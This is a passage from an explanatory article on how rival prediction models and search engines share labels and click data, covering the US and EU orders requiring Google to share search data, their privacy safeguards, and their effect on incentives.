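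**Querying a rival's model** can replace some of the missing labels. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that search engines can query each other and in effect build a shared store of information, but the paper does not test this. In the lock-in example, A needs to query B about only one group-2 user. However, A may also copy B's errors. If one of the two specialists from earlier copies all the other's answers, both are right for the same 60% of users, and quality of experience at α = 2 falls from 0.905 to 0.60. Copying only the answers in the rival's specialty would avoid this drop, but the company has to know where the rival is reliable.

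In simulations by Kwon and colleagues, buying labels raised overall quality but usually lowered quality of experience. The predictors made offers only when their predictions were uncertain, which would not help a predictor that is confidently wrong. For example, a nearest-neighbor predictor that has only seen label 0 predicts 0 with full confidence, so it would never make an offer. It would do better to buy labels from users whose features are unlike any in its data.

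### Orders to share Google's search data

In the web search market, each engine normally gets labels, in the form of clicks, only from its own users, but courts and regulators have begun to change that.

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintains a monopoly in general search. His final judgment, issued in December 2025, requires Google to share data from its web index and its users with "qualified competitors", as Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. The requirements last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, and also cover features such as query corrections, but not advertising data.

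The US judgment may cover some chatbots. A joint court filing from May 2026, published by the US Department of Justice (2026), refers to an applicant's "plan to invest and compete in or with" the relevant markets. A chatbot company that draws people away from search engines could argue that it competes with those markets, but it would still need certification as a qualified competitor.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data sharing. He refused in May because he saw little risk of immediate harm and expected any transfer to take time, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). Google has since asked the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

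In the European Union, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymized data on queries, rankings, views and clicks, on fair terms. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data were 4.5 months old on average. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, Google removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, and the dataset had no meaningful uptake.

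On July 16, 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for a better dataset:

- Chatbots with search functions qualify, as do conventional search engines. Applicants need at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU, and either two years of service there or, for newer companies, more than €50 million in investment.
- Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it or use it to systematically replicate Google's results.
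- Google can delay each record by as little as seven days, and by no more than its own systems do where that is technically feasible. Each recipient can have access for up to five years.
- The price normally covers the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return on the capital needed for it.

The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged the order in the EU's court in Luxembourg on September 29 and asked the court to suspend it. Under the Commission's timetable, Google must complete its pricing offer by January 2027. Rijo's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (2026) reports that the first deliveries could come early that year.

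Both orders run in one direction, from Google to its rivals. A modeler can represent this by giving one predictor every label and the others only their own. In the lock-in example, if A receives every label, it escapes after 2 users on average, while B still takes 17 at α = 2.

### What is the extra data worth?

Figures from the US case show that Google collects far more search data than its rivals. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo (2026) quotes Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would receive the EU data, on a comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing over seven days. Mähl says 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing, which leaves about 3% on both. The court also found that Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing would in 17.5 years, about 16 times the rate.

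These figures measure a difference in data, not in the quality of results. Mähl argues that the difference matters for unusual queries, since any engine can find Facebook's home page for someone who types "Facebook". A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 60% of users prefer the first of two links, and an engine ranks them by which has more clicks, choosing at random if they tie. It gets the order right 60% of the time with one click and 79% of the time with 16. For a common query, the order is almost certain to be right with either 1,000 clicks or 16,000.

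Real search engines use much more than click counts, and they can apply what they learn from one query to similar ones, so the benefit could be smaller. Researchers could measure it by hiding a random part of one engine's click records, retraining its ranking system on the rest, and comparing the results for rare and common queries. The EU deliveries may also create a natural experiment. If click data matter as much as Mähl says, engines that receive them should improve more than engines that do not, with the largest difference on rare queries.

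The privacy filters affect how large that improvement can be. Google's old filter required many people to type the same whole query. The new one removes unusually long queries and queries that contain rare terms, so an unusual combination of common words can get through, but a search for an obscure surname cannot.

### Privacy and incentives

Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's objection that the EU order lacks adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent. A list of searches can identify a person even without a name. The Commission addresses this by breaking up search histories so that recipients cannot easily tell which queries came from the same user. Each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets,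 may not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive any data and every year afterward.

These protections apply to the person who searches, not to the people they search for. Talus (2026), writing to the Commission as chair of the European Data Protection Board, points out that EU privacy law still applies to anyone whose personal data appears in the records. If someone searches for a local doctor, for example, anyone who receives the record has legal duties toward that doctor. Talus also urges the Commission to monitor how well the measures work. The Commission plans a review every two years and can reopen the case if new attacks make it easier to identify users.

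Mähl complains that no outside auditor checks the costs and filters that Google reports, even though recipients must pass audits. Overstated costs would raise the price, and overly strict filters would remove the rare queries that rivals most need.

Google also argues, in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, that the US remedies would discourage competitors from building their own products. The EU rules are meant to prevent this through the ban on replicating Google's results, the delay of at least seven days and the five-year limit. The Commission adds that Google still has reason to innovate because it keeps its algorithms and shares only part of its data.

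This reply does not fully answer the free-riding problem that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. When Google tests an unfamiliar link near the top of its results, its own users get worse results if the link is bad. Rivals can later learn from the clicks, and they normally pay only the cost of sharing the data, not of collecting it. The delay gives Google at least a week in which only its own users benefit from the test. That may be enough for news, where results soon go out of date, but it protects little of the value of finding the best page for a question that people will still ask years later.
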